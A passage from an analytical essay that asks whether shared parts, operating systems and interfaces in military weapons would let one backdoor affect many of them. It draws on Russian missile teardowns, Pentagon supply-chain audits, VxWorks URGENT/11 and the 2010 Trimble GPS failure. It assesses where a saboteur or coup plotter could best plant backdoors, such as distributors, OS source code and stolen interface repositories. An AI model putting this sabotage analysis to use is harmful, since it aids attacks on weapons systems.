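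RUSI's inspectors found 31 foreign parts in each of two Russian cruise missiles, the 9M727, which is fired from the Iskander launcher, and the Kh-101, which is launched from aircraft. Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank* lists AMD among the makers of the 9M727's parts, and Intel and AMD's subsidiary Xilinx among the makers of the Kh-101's. Ukrainian intelligence has since found an AMD FPGA in the Iskander-1000, a new ballistic missile, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms*. AMD's products, including Xilinx's, are therefore in at least three different Russian missiles, but these accounts don't show that the three contain the same product.

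But the Iskander-1000 also has many suppliers. Ukraine named 35 companies as the suppliers of 63 of its 140 critical components, an average of fewer than two each. An attacker could choose among many suppliers, but most would give access to very little of the missile.

### One board in a missile and a helicopter

The most telling find is that a Kh-101 cruise missile and a Ka-52 attack helicopter contained the same type of circuit board, with the same foreign components. Conflict Armament Research documented the missile's on-board computer in May 2022 and the helicopter's in July. Both were versions of a Russian computer called the Baget-53-15.

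The Kh-101 and the Ka-52 contain the same computer, though they do very different jobs. The Kh-101 is a missile that flies itself to a target up to an estimated 3,500 kilometres away and destroys itself there, while the Ka-52 is a helicopter that carries a crew over the battlefield and is meant to return. Anyone who measured the variety of Russia's arsenal by counting types of weapon would have listed them as separate platforms and missed the computer they share.

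Two missiles seem to share another Baget model, the 62-04. A profile of the Iskander on WiredGov reports that both the cruise missile and the ballistic missile fired from that launcher carry it. RUSI's researchers demonstrated its use in the cruise missile, while the evidence for the ballistic missile is a 2013 company report that names the computer as a product for the Iskander-M. In the ballistic missile, the computer processes images from the seeker in the last phase of flight so that the missile can classify mobile targets. A shared component this close to the decisions about aiming is much more valuable to someone who wants command of the missiles than a shared power supply.

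Hayes reports that in July 2022 investigators also found circuit boards from the same satellite navigation unit, the SN-99, in four models of Russian missile. Judging by the dates in his table, they seem to have examined only four models by then (the 3M14, the 9M727, the Kh-101 and the Kh-59M). If so, every model they had opened contained an SN-99. Those four models make up 34 of the 54 Russian missiles that the investigators had documented by April 2025, or 63%. This is about as close as public evidence comes to a figure for coverage, but the missiles that investigators reach are not a random sample of an arsenal, and later missiles of the same models may carry a different unit.

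Kometa, a newer navigation module, is used even more widely. It combines several antennas and filters out jamming, and Russia fits it to missiles, drones and guided bombs, according to Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence listed 37 foreign components in it, 28 of them American, and an FPGA from the American company Altera does the signal processing. But the design varies. Versions with 16 antennas are in mass use, Russia is preparing a version with 20, and some drones carry 32-element antennas of the same general kind from China or from Russia's drone factory at Alabuga.

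The number of weapon names can exaggerate variety. According to Militarnyi, about 90% of the structural elements and systems in the air-launched Kinzhal and the Iskander-M's ballistic missile are identical or very similar, so an inventory that lists them as two platforms overstates how much they differ.

Some of the parts that different weapons share are Russian or Belarusian, and lists of foreign parts tend to leave these out or play them down. Hayes notes that oscillators branded by the Russian company Morion appear in the Iskander-M, the Kinzhal and the Kh-101. According to United24 Media, the Belarusian chipmaker Integral is linked to the production of the Kh-101 and the 9M727. If a country replaces imports with chips from its few domestic makers, its weapons may have more suppliers in common than before.

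### From a shared part to a shared effect

All this damages the claim that different weapons have different insides. It does less damage to the claim that commanding them is hard.

Weapons can contain chips from the same maker without sharing any part. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments each sell thousands of products, which have separate designs and are often made in separate factories. Altering one design would affect only the weapons that use it. To affect the rest, an attacker would have to corrupt something the designs share, such as the company's design software, and then get the result past each product's testing.

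Many of the parts are also simple. Bilousova and colleagues count 1,057 parts, of which 180 are transistors, voltage regulators, capacitors, power converters, amplifiers or relays. A sabotaged capacitor could fail and disable its circuit, but it can't store instructions about where a missile should go. Some of the 336 parts listed in the table only as "microchips" are probably not much more complex.

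An analysis of the Iskander-M's inertial navigation system, which works out the missile's position from its own movements, gives a better idea of what the typical American chip does. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, found that 78% of the parts it could identify were of US origin, and that Analog Devices had made almost 40% of those. (The published percentages would fit a total of only 32 parts, so 78% may mean 25 chips.) B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* lists their functions as signal processing, analogue-to-digital conversion, electrical isolation, power management and memory. These functions are essential, and a missile with a bad converter would probably miss. But a converter handles a stream of measurements that doesn't identify a target, a launch order or a friendly city. An attacker who controlled it would have a good way to make the missile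 fail, but would still have to do most of the adaptation work needed to command it.

The same applies to the shared navigation units. A false position could send a missile astray, but to steer it to a chosen place, an attacker would have to adapt the attack separately for each model that carries the receiver.

The Baget computers are harder to dismiss because they run the programs that use all these measurements. The most important question is how much software the Kh-101 and the Ka-52 share, including any common operating system. The investigators' comparison doesn't answer it, because they compared boards. Identical boards can run quite different programs, and chip markings don't show which ones.

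Ridl's *Vulnerability Assessment of Russian Systems Using Chinese Microelectronics* (2025) tries to infer effects directly from parts by rating Russian systems that contain Chinese components. It gives identical ratings to several sizes of the same company's drone engine, which suggests that the ratings depend more on the supplier's nationality than on how each product works. They are better read as a list of things to investigate.

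### Can anyone aim at a part sold through middlemen?

Most of these chips reached Russian factories indirectly. Bilousova and colleagues found that, for the 155 companies in their study, the share of sales to Russia that went through third countries rose from 54% in 2021 to 98% in the last quarter of 2022. One European manufacturer, whose relay was found in a North Korean missile, told the investigators that such parts are made in bulk for many civilian industries, without serial numbers, and that it could not track them after resale. Hayes found no evidence that any of the manufacturers whose brands the investigators recorded had exported parts for missiles or drones directly to Russia since the invasion.

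This is a serious difficulty for an attacker inside the chip factory. The attacker can't tell which ten or so of a million identical chips will end up in missiles, so all of them must be altered, which gives the civilian customers who receive the rest a chance to notice. The attacker also can't predict when the chips will reach a weapon. Hayes describes a batch of Japanese components that went to a Hong Kong company in 2017. Some had ended up in drones used against Saudi Arabia by 2019, and investigators found another in a Shahed drone in Ukraine in 2023. A backdoor in that batch would have reached two conflicts four years apart, so it would have been of little use for seizing a force all at once.

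An attacker at a distributor has a much easier job. The investigators traced hundreds of supply chains for parts from different manufacturers, and many led to a handful of large distributors. A distributor knows more about its customers than the factory does, and can tamper with only one shipment. The parts can also move fast. One Shahed that came down in April 2023 contained a power converter made that January. The middlemen who hide Russia's purchases from sanctions officials may therefore also be a chokepoint. But a distributor handles finished parts, so somebody would first have to design and make convincing altered versions to replace them.

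### The parts keep changing

An attacker can't count on a weapon's mix of parts staying the same. In spring 2026 Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's representative for sanctions policy, reported that Dutch parts had disappeared from newly recovered Shaheds, replaced by Chinese and Taiwanese ones of "questionable" quality. Militarnyi reported that the earlier drones had contained 12 Dutch parts of four main types, including processors and an inertial measurement unit. Vlasiuk's job is to make sanctions work, so his remark about quality deserves some scepticism, but a change of brand is easy to check. He also acknowledged that the drones still contained American and European parts made as recently as 2025.

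The components in cruise missiles have changed as well. Hayes reports that in one Kh-69 that investigators recovered in August 2024, 29% of the components dated 2021 were Russian, as were 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024. The company that makes the SN-99 stopped buying from Europe immediately after the invasion and bought more from China.

An attacker who had spent years getting a backdoor into a Dutch processor would have lost access to the newest Shaheds within months, even if nobody had discovered the backdoor. Counting platforms misses this kind of variety, because two drones of the same type built a year apart can contain different parts. It protects best where a force uses up weapons quickly, since a missile stored for twenty years keeps its original parts, including any with a backdoor.

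But the new sources aren't necessarily more varied than the old ones. Sellers in China and Hong Kong supplied 33% of Russia's semiconductor imports in 2021 and more than 87% in the last quarter of 2022, according to Bilousova and colleagues, although factories elsewhere made roughly 55% of the chips those sellers supplied in that quarter. Russia's weapons are now less exposed to tampering by Western governments and more exposed to tampering by anyone who can influence Chinese traders.

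### What the Pentagon knows about its own suppliers

No enemy has published a comparable inventory of American weapons. The best public account of their suppliers comes from auditors, and much of it is about what the Pentagon doesn't know. The Pentagon estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce its weapons and other goods, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025).

The main federal purchasing database lists the United States as the country of origin for about 96% of Pentagon spending on goods between 2020 and 2024. That figure is a poor guide to where components come from, because the database records only one country for each finished product. It lists 114 of 115 contracts related to the F-35 fighter as American, yet the prime contractor found Chinese magnets in some of the aircraft. It also classes nearly all of the $1.3 billion that the Pentagon spent on microcircuits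 as American. But Pentagon officials estimate that 88% of all microelectronics production, and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing, takes place overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China.

The department's attempts to trace its suppliers have had mixed results. After five years, one project had identified the country of origin of the first two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the F-35's roughly 40,000 parts. Officials estimated that this still left out more than 90% of the suppliers that provide components and raw materials for those parts. A second project gathered data on 732 weapons and programmes, mostly about the companies nearest the top of the supply chain. It traced three tiers of suppliers for the MQ-9 Reaper drone and found them mainly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate study then found Chinese involvement further down the chain. The mapping project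 was on pause by March 2025.

The simplest explanation for the gaps is that contracts don't require suppliers to answer questions about their supply chains. When the agency that buys the Pentagon's spare parts surveyed 63 suppliers, 37 agreed to take part and only five had responded fully by the time of the audit. Some that refused cited the extra work or said the information was proprietary. Commercial software that infers supply chains from shipping records and company filings was 60 to 70% accurate in an Air Force assessment. The Army knows much more about its ammunition because the government owns the designs, and the Army used that knowledge to find several Chinese sources in the supply chain for 155 mm shells.

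These projects are mostly meant to identify where a part comes from, although officials have used one of them to compare risks across several weapons. GAO's account doesn't indicate that anyone could look up a memory chip and get a list of every weapon that contains it. Without such a list, nobody can show that American weapons use different parts, so the argument from variety rests on an assumption. The opposing argument, that American weapons share many parts, is also unproven. The parts found in Russian weapons make considerable sharing plausible, but Russia is buying under sanctions from whoever will sell, so American weapons may not follow the same pattern.

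The difficulty of knowing which parts are in which weapons also hinders attackers, but some more than others. To command a particular missile, an attacker must know that the altered chip will end up inside it and what software the chip will work with. An outsider will struggle to learn this if the Pentagon can't, so the attacker probably needs a source inside the contractor. An attacker who only wants widespread failures can do without this knowledge, planting the altered chip and letting the supply chain distribute it.

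### The few makers of FPGAs

Concentration in the American supply chain is easiest to see in FPGAs. Xilinx provided roughly half of the "Free World's" defence-grade FPGAs, according to MEPTEC Report's *AMD Acquisition of XILINX has Unintended Consequence* (2020). The estimate comes from a vendor warning its industry about a shortage, so it is hardly neutral. But Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* also finds that suppliers are few and geographically concentrated. It adds that US firms tend to put cost first and invest far too little in the security of these chips.

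A company with half the market could have its chips in much more than half the weapons. Suppose a weapon contains three FPGAs, and each is equally likely to come from Xilinx or from a competitor. The chance that at least one is a Xilinx chip is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. In practice engineers tend to use one maker's tools throughout a project, which would bring the figure closer to 50%. Either figure covers all the different FPGAs Xilinx sells, rather than any one chip.

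The narrowest point in the supply chain may be a less obvious company than the chip's maker. Hart recounts in *One Supply Chain Monopoly Comes to an End* that for a time, though no longer, only one American supplier had qualified to perform a particular assembly step that these FPGAs need. Hart warned that relying on one firm could lead to a critical shortage of FPGAs, without which defence guidance systems might not work. Such a shortage would be a form of denial that needs no attacker. The firm would also have suited a saboteur, because it handled chips bound for quite different weapons.

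Bilousova and colleagues point out that many of the parts in Russian equipment come from well-known American firms that also make advanced microelectronics for the US military. A government that put a backdoor into one of these firms' standard products would risk putting it into its own weapons, which is a good reason to tamper with individual shipments instead. A usurper targeting the home country's own forces would not have that reason to avoid standard products.

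## VxWorks and the move to common software in weapons

Two weapons with no chips in common may still run the same operating system. VxWorks, a real-time operating system from the American company Wind River, runs factory robots, wireless routers, medical equipment, aircraft and spacecraft, according to The Register's *Oh sh*t's, 11* (2019). The discovery of serious flaws in VxWorks in 2019 gave outsiders a chance to see how far a weakness in such software reaches.

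### Eleven flaws in one component

In July 2019, the security company Armis announced that it had found eleven flaws, which it named URGENT/11, in VxWorks (Armis, 2019). All were in IPnet, the component that lets a device exchange data using the internet's standard protocols. Six were critical, because an attacker could take over a device by sending it specially made packets. An attacker could use the other five to interrupt a device's work, leak information from it or interfere with its network address.

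Armis estimated that the flaws exposed more than 200 million of the two billion devices that run VxWorks. Arlen Baker, Wind River's chief security architect, replied in *Urgent/11 further boosts VxWorks security* that nobody had confirmed the figure and that the company did not believe it was that high. He said the flaws affected a small subset of customers, mainly those with modems, routers and printers at the edge of office networks, but gave no number. Neither company was neutral, since Armis sells protection for such devices and Wind River sells the operating system. Device makers build VxWorks into their own products, and the Armis researchers acknowledged that it is hard to tell which devices contain it.

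Even if 200 million devices were exposed, a single attack probably could not have taken over all of them. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaws in *Wind River VxWorks (Update A)* (2019). For four of the six critical ones, it judged that the most likely result was a crash, though running the attacker's code was possible. A fifth depended on timing so exact that nobody could trigger it reliably on some processors. Not every version had every flaw. Craig Young of the security company Tripwire told TechTarget, in *URGENT/11 VxWorks vulnerabilities affect millions of devices*, that a working attack would probably fit one product and a certain range of its versions, because it required specific knowledge of VxWorks. Attackers would therefore probably have had to adapt their attack to each product, and would have found it much easier to crash devices than to control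 them.

The flaws are more worrying as evidence of how long a weakness can stay hidden, since they had been in VxWorks for up to thirteen years. According to Armis, the main public register of software vulnerabilities had listed only 13 in VxWorks over the system's 32-year history. A deliberately concealed backdoor might well stay hidden for as long as these flaws did.

### The editions for aircraft

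Wind River also sells editions of VxWorks for equipment that needs safety certification, where regulators or their delegates approve software whose failure could kill people. According to Wind River, two of these editions, VxWorks 653 and VxWorks Cert Edition, did not have the flaws. Engineers would be most likely to choose these editions for flight controls. Counting every machine that ran VxWorks as exposed would therefore have wrongly included some of the machines whose failure would be most dangerous.

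Wind River's statement was slightly too broad. In July 2019 CISA warned that one line of VxWorks 653, the 3.x multi-core edition, might have the flaws, and it later listed that line as affected. The certified version of that line did not have them, and neither did VxWorks 5.3 to 6.4, which are older than the affected releases. A weapon whose software had not been modernised since the early 2000s would therefore not have had the flaws.

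An earlier flaw suggests why certified editions may avoid some problems. Press reports speculated that it endangered the Boeing 787 airliner, but Wind River answered that the 787 runs VxWorks 653, a "different, but related" system without the optional component at fault. Developers have to document and test every feature in a certified system, which is expensive, so they have a good reason to leave out anything an aircraft doesn't need.

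This protection doesn't extend to the processor underneath. Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in the design of common processors, let one program read data that belongs to another. Wind River's *Security Vulnerability Response Information* lists both VxWorks 653 and VxWorks Cert among the affected products, along with several versions of Linux. The flaws didn't give an attacker control of the system, but they affected certified and ordinary editions alike.

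Certification also protects less reliably against a planted backdoor than against an accidental flaw in an optional component. An insider at Wind River could put the backdoor into code that every edition needs. At the strictest level, developers have to trace code to a written requirement, which makes an unexplained function harder to hide, but reviewers are mostly looking for mistakes rather than sabotage.

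### The same code under other names

Wind River acquired IPnet in 2006 when it bought Interpeak, which had already licensed the component to other makers of operating systems. In October 2019 CISA published a second advisory, now titled *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)*, which extended the warning to those makers' products. They included Enea's OSE and INTEGRITY, from Wind River's competitor Green Hills Software.

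| Operating system | Maker | Did it have flaws from URGENT/11? |
|---|---|---|
| VxWorks 5.3 to 6.4 | Wind River | No |
| VxWorks 6.5 to 6.9 and early releases of VxWorks 7 | Wind River | Yes |
| VxWorks Cert | Wind River | No |
| VxWorks 653, versions 2.x and earlier | Wind River | No |
| VxWorks 653 multi-core 3.x, uncertified | Wind River | Yes |
| OSE4 and OSE5 | Enea | Yes |
| INTEGRITY, versions from 2003 to 2006 | Green Hills Software | Yes |

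Suppose a force has a fighter that runs VxWorks 653 version 2, a missile that runs VxWorks 6.4, a radio that runs VxWorks 6.9 and an armoured vehicle that runs INTEGRITY from 2005 with Interpeak's component. Only the radio and the vehicle would have had the flaws, although a list of brands would show the radio sharing an operating system with the fighter and the missile, and the vehicle using a different one.

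Finding every copy of IPnet was difficult even for the companies involved. Microsoft told CISA that it had never shipped IPnet with its real-time operating system, ThreadX, but that some hardware makers could have combined the two. The organization behind ITRON, a specification that many companies and universities have used to build operating systems, said that each user would have to check. CISA's page, last updated in September 2024, still lists no response from IP Infusion, a maker of networking software. A military buyer several contracts away from Interpeak would have found it even harder to trace copies.

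Of the products CISA added, INTEGRITY matters most for weapons. Green Hills Software (2004) announced that it was offering Interpeak's networking code for INTEGRITY-178B, its edition for aircraft that need the highest level of safety certification. By 2011, INTEGRITY-178B ran on the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the B-2 bomber, the C-17, C-130J and A400M transports and the GPS III satellites, according to a company announcement in EEJournal (2011). But the networking code was optional, and neither announcement shows that any of these systems used it. CISA's entry for INTEGRITY doesn't single out the aircraft edition.

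Green Hills had a similar problem with its later networking product, GHnet v2. Green Hills Software's *GHnet v2 Product Security Advisory* explains that the product is based on code from a company called Treck, in which a third party found several flaws. The company argues that the flaws did less harm in its version because INTEGRITY can run networking code in a partition, a walled-off part of the computer's memory. A program in one partition is not supposed to be able to access another's code or data. If the partitions work as intended, an attacker who has taken over the networking code still can't change the flight controls.

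A backdoor in the operating system would bypass this protection, because the operating system creates and enforces the partitions. INTEGRITY-178B's customer list is therefore good evidence for the chokepoint side. Very different aircraft depend on one company's code, and an attacker who compromised that code could in principle interfere with all the software running on it.

But the aircraft don't necessarily run identical copies. *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2009), from CCEVS, the US body that certifies the security of such products, lists one version of INTEGRITY-178B, on one type of PowerPC processor, in the F-35's cockpit display system. Someone who tampered with that finished copy would reach only that display. To reach the B-2 and the C-17 too, an attacker would have to alter the source code or the tools Green Hills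 uses to build its versions, then wait for each aircraft to receive a new one. That might be enough for denial, but command would still require adapting the attack to each aircraft.

### The law on modular open systems

US law now promotes common software and hardware interfaces. Section 4401 of Title 10 of the US Code requires major weapons programmes that reached certain development milestones after 1 January 2019 to use a modular open system approach "to the maximum extent practicable". Congress extended the requirement to other defence programmes in 2021. The aim is to build weapons from modules that plug together, so that the Pentagon can replace a radar or a computer without depending on the original manufacturer.

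The heads of the armed services have twice told their officials to take open systems seriously. The first order, from January 2019, named particular standards, including FACE, SOSA and VICTORY, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Pentagon reinforces mandate for electronics design open-systems standards* (2019). The second, *Modular Open Systems Approach for Department of Defense Weapon Systems* (2024), is a memorandum of 17 December from the secretaries of the Navy, Army and Air Force. It argues that the forces must be able to add new capabilities quickly because threats change quickly.

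FACE, the Future Airborne Capability Environment, is the standard for avionics software. It defines how an application gets services, such as sending a message or reading a sensor, from the rest of the aircraft's computer. If two aircraft provide those services in the same way, a programmer can move a navigation program from one to the other with much less rewriting. FACE is meant for every type of military aircraft, according to Station HYPO's *Pentagon on the Cusp of Open Systems Breakthrough* (2025). SOSA, the Sensor Open Systems Architecture, applies to sensor equipment such as radars. Among other things, it specifies the sizes and connections of plug-in electronics cards, so that a card from one company fits a slot in another company's box. VICTORY is a similar standard for the electronics in ground vehicles.

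These standards remain separate. In August 2025 the three services held a panel on how to align five of them, according to an events list from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. The Department of the Navy's *Naval MOSA Implementation Guide* (2025) says the techniques are still under development.

### What becomes common and what becomes replaceable

A programme that adopts the approach first divides the weapon into modules. For the Army's Precision Strike Missile, these include guidance, propulsion and payload, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025). The programme then chooses which connections between modules to standardise. A weapon may have thousands of connections, so GAO recommends concentrating on modules that are likely to change or break, or that have to work with other systems. For each important connection, the programme adopts an open standard or, if none is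 suitable, buys the right to use the contractor's interface design. Other companies can then offer modules that fit.

So far, the only thing that two weapons necessarily share is the interface, which GAO compares to a wall socket. A kettle and a lamp have the same plug, but a fault in the kettle's wiring doesn't mean the lamp has the same fault. As with the 1553 data bus, a weakness in the standard would affect many more weapons than a backdoor in one company's card.

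A module becomes common when several programmes choose it. Officials hope for this because bigger orders bring lower prices, but the law doesn't require it. The Army expects other aviation programmes to reuse components that fit the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a new tilt-rotor, and a board of its aviation officials meets every month to look for parts that more than one aircraft can use. A Navy office develops avionics for several types of aircraft at once.

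### More coverage or less?

The worry that one backdoor could affect many weapons therefore comes mostly from the reuse of components. If six aircraft programmes buy the same computer to save money, a backdoor in that computer could affect all six.

Standard interfaces may also reduce the work of adapting an attack to each weapon, which has so far been the best protection against an attacker taking command of it. The 2021 law provides for contractors to deliver machine-readable descriptions of a weapon's software interfaces, along with documents that explain what individual data fields mean. These interfaces can carry targeting data and command-and-control instructions. The services must keep the descriptions in repositories with a central index. An attacker who stole them would know which field holds a target's position in many weapons, which could take months to work out from a captured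 missile. This would save much of the research, but the attacker would still need access to the weapon and would have to get past its safety interlocks.

Adversaries may be able to get some interface standards without stealing them. In December 2024 Congress told the Pentagon to publish its standards for modular systems within a year, except where officials obtain an exemption for a particular contract. Programme officials told GAO that public interfaces could help adversaries find vulnerabilities. Publication also helps defenders, because independent engineers can look for weaknesses and a monitor can check whether a module is sending messages it doesn't need to send.

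The approach arguably lowers coverage, because the alternative is often a weapon that one contractor designs, updates and repairs for decades. Anyone who corrupts that contractor can compromise the whole fleet. With open interfaces, the Pentagon can buy the same kind of module from several companies, so a backdoor in one company's product reaches only the modules that company supplied. If somebody discovers the backdoor, the owner can replace the module without redesigning the aircraft.

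Which argument is right depends on how many suppliers there are before and after the change. Suppose a force has ten types of aircraft in equal numbers, each with a mission computer from a different company. An attacker who corrupts one company reaches 10% of the aircraft. If all ten types adopt a standard slot for the computer and five companies share the orders equally, the attacker reaches 20%, even though the market is open and competitive. If one company wins every order, the attacker reaches 100% by corrupting that company. But if a single company had supplied all ten types from the start, moving to five suppliers would cut the attacker's reach from 100% to 20%.

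An open standard doesn't guarantee several suppliers. When Green Hills extended its certification under edition 3.0 of FACE to Intel processors, its INTEGRITY-178 tuMP was still the only operating system certified for that edition, according to a company announcement in eBOM's *Green Hills Software Extends FACE 3.0 Conformance to Include Intel Architecture*. A programme that required a certified product would have had one choice. Other products can be certified later, but a contract competition usually has one winner, and only that product goes into the aircraft. To get the protection the optimists describe, the Pentagon would have to keep buying from at least two companies, in smaller orders and at higher prices, which goes against one of the main reasons for adopting the standards.

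Easy replacement has a similar drawback. It helps a force recover from a backdoor that someone has found, but does little against one that stays hidden until the day of a coup. Somebody could also plant a new backdoor in each replacement before it is delivered.

### How far programmes have gone

GAO's 2025 review examined 20 weapons programmes that had started since Congress passed the original law in 2016. Fourteen reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent, including all six Army programmes. None of the 20 provided a formal analysis of whether the benefits would justify the costs, because Pentagon policy doesn't explicitly require one. Officials mostly decided based on short-term budgets and schedules, or because a senior leader had insisted.

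Some of the fourteen designed a whole weapon around replaceable modules, while others only made sure that it could communicate with other systems. Only four set out the minimum list of major components in their requests to industry. The new frigate programme did not identify its major components in its main planning documents, even though the law or Pentagon policy required it to. The approach is supposed to reduce the 70% of a weapon's lifetime cost that comes after purchase, but programme offices have little reason to spend this year's money on it.

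Reuse across programmes, which matters most for coverage, was rarer than the law's supporters would like. Of nine offices GAO asked that oversee groups of programmes, only two had a formal process for finding opportunities to share modular designs. The services were still setting up their interface repositories, and Pentagon engineers worried that programmes wouldn't be able to use each other's files without common formats. The lack of common formats would also make stolen files somewhat harder to use. The approach has probably not yet given American weapons as many common parts as its critics might fear, or as many alternative suppliers as its supporters promise.

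Air-launched weapons are a partial exception. The Air Force office responsible for them requires all its new programmes to follow the Weapon Open Systems Architecture standard. Companies have begun to offer it to the Navy without being required to.

GAO's examples also show that a weapon can share components with others without following the modular approach. The Air Force had planned a modular radar for the B-52 bomber, but leaders told the programme to save money by using an existing radar. Officials then decided they could not afford the further $40 million to $60 million needed to make that radar modular. It was already in use on several other aircraft, so choosing it gave the B-52 a component in common with them.

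The Navy's new AARGM-ER missile and the Air Force's new Stand-in Attack Weapon both derive from an earlier Navy missile, and the Air Force is basing its weapon on a modified AARGM-ER design. The Navy decided against a modular approach because of cost and schedule, but the Air Force's acquisition chief insisted on one so that other companies could supply upgrades later. The two missiles may therefore share the most when they are new and become less alike as the Air Force replaces modules that the Navy can't easily change in its own missile.

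## The 2010 failure of one maker's military GPS receivers

A weapon probably gets its position from GPS, whatever parts it contains. The US armed forces use GPS equipment in nearly every type of system they own, including aircraft, ships and munitions, according to GAO's *Global Positioning System* (2010). Controllers at Schriever Air Force Base in Colorado send data to the satellites, which broadcast it to receivers. Each receiver calculates its position from its distance to four or more satellites. All military receivers depend on the same satellites, but each armed service buys its own receivers from several makers.

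In January 2010 the Air Force changed the GPS signal, and 8,000 to 10,000 military receivers, all from one division of the Californian company Trimble, had trouble locking on to the satellites. The change was an unintentional test of how much the variety of military hardware limits the reach of a single fault.

### How the change stopped the receivers

Newer military receivers contained a security device called the Selective Availability Anti-Spoofing Module, or SAASM. Spoofing means broadcasting false GPS signals to mislead a receiver. Troops had been getting SAASM receivers since 2004, but GAO found that the ground-control software needed to use the module fully was 52 months late. The receivers therefore carried code that nobody had used with the real signal for at least five years.

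The Air Force installed the new software on 11 January. GPS World's *The System* explains that the satellites then began sending a code that let SAASM receivers check that a message really came from GPS. An Air Force spokesman, Joe Davidson, said the change altered some message bits that only the military uses, according to HeraldNet's *GPS glitch hit some military systems in January*. Most makers' receivers completed the check and kept working, but Trimble's couldn't complete it, and some of them kept losing the signal.

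The Air Force first blamed defective software in the receivers, then called the problem one of compatibility. By the end of the year, the official explanation was again that the receivers were at fault. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2010) attributes the failure to eight Trimble models that did not comply with the published specification for the signal. The GPS Wing, the Air Force office that ran the programme, listed "incorrect implementation/interpretation" of a security function among that year's receiver faults in its *GPSW Panel Session* (2010). The word "interpretation" suggests that the specification may have been hard to read correctly, as it was for some of the programmers in the missile-defence experiments, although the other receiver makers followed it correctly.

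### Diagnosis and repair

A few military users reported the problem, and the Air Force and Trimble found the cause in less than two weeks. Going back to the old software would have restored the receivers, but the Air Force needed the new version to control its next generation of satellites, the first of which it launched that May. It decided to repair the receivers instead.

The temporary repair was a special key that switched off the message check in Trimble's receivers. They then worked normally, but without the extra protection against false signals that the upgrade was partly meant to provide. Trimble also wrote a permanent software patch, which the military was still installing at the end of 2010. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2011) records that the programme had finished by the end of 2011. The full repair therefore took at least eleven months and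 possibly almost two years.

The receivers were difficult to find. The trade newspaper SpaceNews reported that a crisis team contacted military users around the world, including in Iraq and Afghanistan, to ask whether they had any Trimble receivers. Some didn't know, because the receiver was inside another piece of equipment or somewhere they couldn't reach. The Air Force paid Trimble up to $900,000, without inviting other bids, to help find them.

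Two weeks is quick for an engineering diagnosis but would be far too slow during a coup. The repair also relied on the manufacturer's honesty. Trimble had good reason to help fix an accidental fault, but if someone at the company had planted it, the Air Force might have been relying on that same person to find it. The only safeguard was the government's own security certification, which Trimble's patches had to pass.

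### Why the tests missed the fault

SatNews' *U.S. Air Force — Positions Themselves For Improved Global Positioning* (2010), published four days before the change, reported that the Air Force had tested the upgrade extensively to make sure it would not affect military or civilian users. But a spokesman admitted in the Associated Press' *Air Force* (2010) that the testers had no samples of the Trimble type of receiver. Trimble had run its own tests, using Air Force specifications, and found no problem. It seems nobody had tried the new ground software with these receivers before the satellites began broadcasting the change.

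Variety makes such an oversight more likely. If 1% of receivers have a fault and testers choose receivers at random, a sample of 100 has only a 63% chance of including a faulty one. Testers would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Testing one of each model takes much less work, but it requires a complete list of the models in use, and the crisis team's search suggests that nobody had one.

Problems with military receivers have since prompted the GPS office to obtain a large number of them for testing before future changes, according to DOT&E's *NAVSTAR GPS*. The testing office also noted that the Air Force had not yet satisfactorily acted on an earlier recommendation to test new and old receivers as soon as possible.

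### One percent of receivers, 86 weapon systems

The US military had more than 800,000 GPS receivers in use, according to CBS News' *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS*, so the 8,000 to 10,000 from Trimble made up at most 1.25% of them. Officials said only that this many could have been affected, and that some equipment containing them had no trouble. In February, the head of Air Force Space Command had spoken of "a handful" of receivers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signaling Intent*.

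The 800,000 receivers presumably included older ones without SAASM, which the new code would not have affected. Even if only half of the total had the module, Trimble's receivers would have been 2% to 2.5% of those that the change could disrupt, and the great majority kept working.

The failure looks more serious when measured by weapon systems instead of receivers. SpaceNews found a contract notice in which the Air Force said that at least 86 weapon systems used the affected type of receiver. An earlier version of the story, which a blog reposted as *GPS Compatibility Problem Sidelines Some U.S. Weapons Systems* (2010), reported that some of these systems could not be used until the problem was fixed. The Air Force took the notice down within days and refused to tell the Associated Press how many weapons had been affected. The figure of 86 therefore covers systems that contained the receiver,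 and the number that stopped working remains unpublished.

It is also hard to say what share of the arsenal the 86 systems represent. CBS News reported that at least 100 American defence systems relied on GPS, so the share could be as high as 86%. GAO's *GPS Modernization* (2024) counts about 700 types of weapon system that will need the newest receivers. That total is later and may be defined differently, but 86 is about 12% of it, roughly ten times the share of receivers.

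Those systems had about 100 of the affected receivers each on average. Dividing 800,000 receivers among 700 types gives more than 1,100 per type, although many receivers are handheld sets that soldiers carry. The failure therefore probably hit small fleets, or only some of the copies in larger ones. A usurper who gained command of weapons in the same pattern would control small numbers of many types, and perhaps not enough of any one type.

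The Air Force named only two weapons in its notice, and the evidence for one of them is weak. The evidence is stronger for the X-47B, an experimental jet-powered drone that the Navy was developing for aircraft carriers. According to the notice, the drone was grounded and the programme was losing almost $1 million a day. But the Navy's programme manager, Captain Jeffrey Penfield, told SpaceNews that a solution had arrived within a month, and a Navy spokeswoman said the programme had not been delayed. The Air Force wrote the notice to justify awarding a contract without competition, so it had a reason to emphasise the cost.

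The other weapon was Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell. SpaceNews, citing the notice, reported that the Army had suspended its use because a receiver that passed on wrong information could make a round fall on friendly troops or civilians. Davidson later told the Associated Press that Excalibur's problem turned out to be a different one. The Air Force maintained that the fault had not stopped the use of any weapon already in service. Excalibur is therefore poor evidence of how far the fault spread. But if the Army did stop firing the shells because it suspected the receivers, suspicion alone deprived it of the weapon for a while.

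In the confirmed cases, receivers lost a signal. The accident did not let anyone steer the X-47B, and it does not show how much work that would have taken.

### The same signal in different receivers

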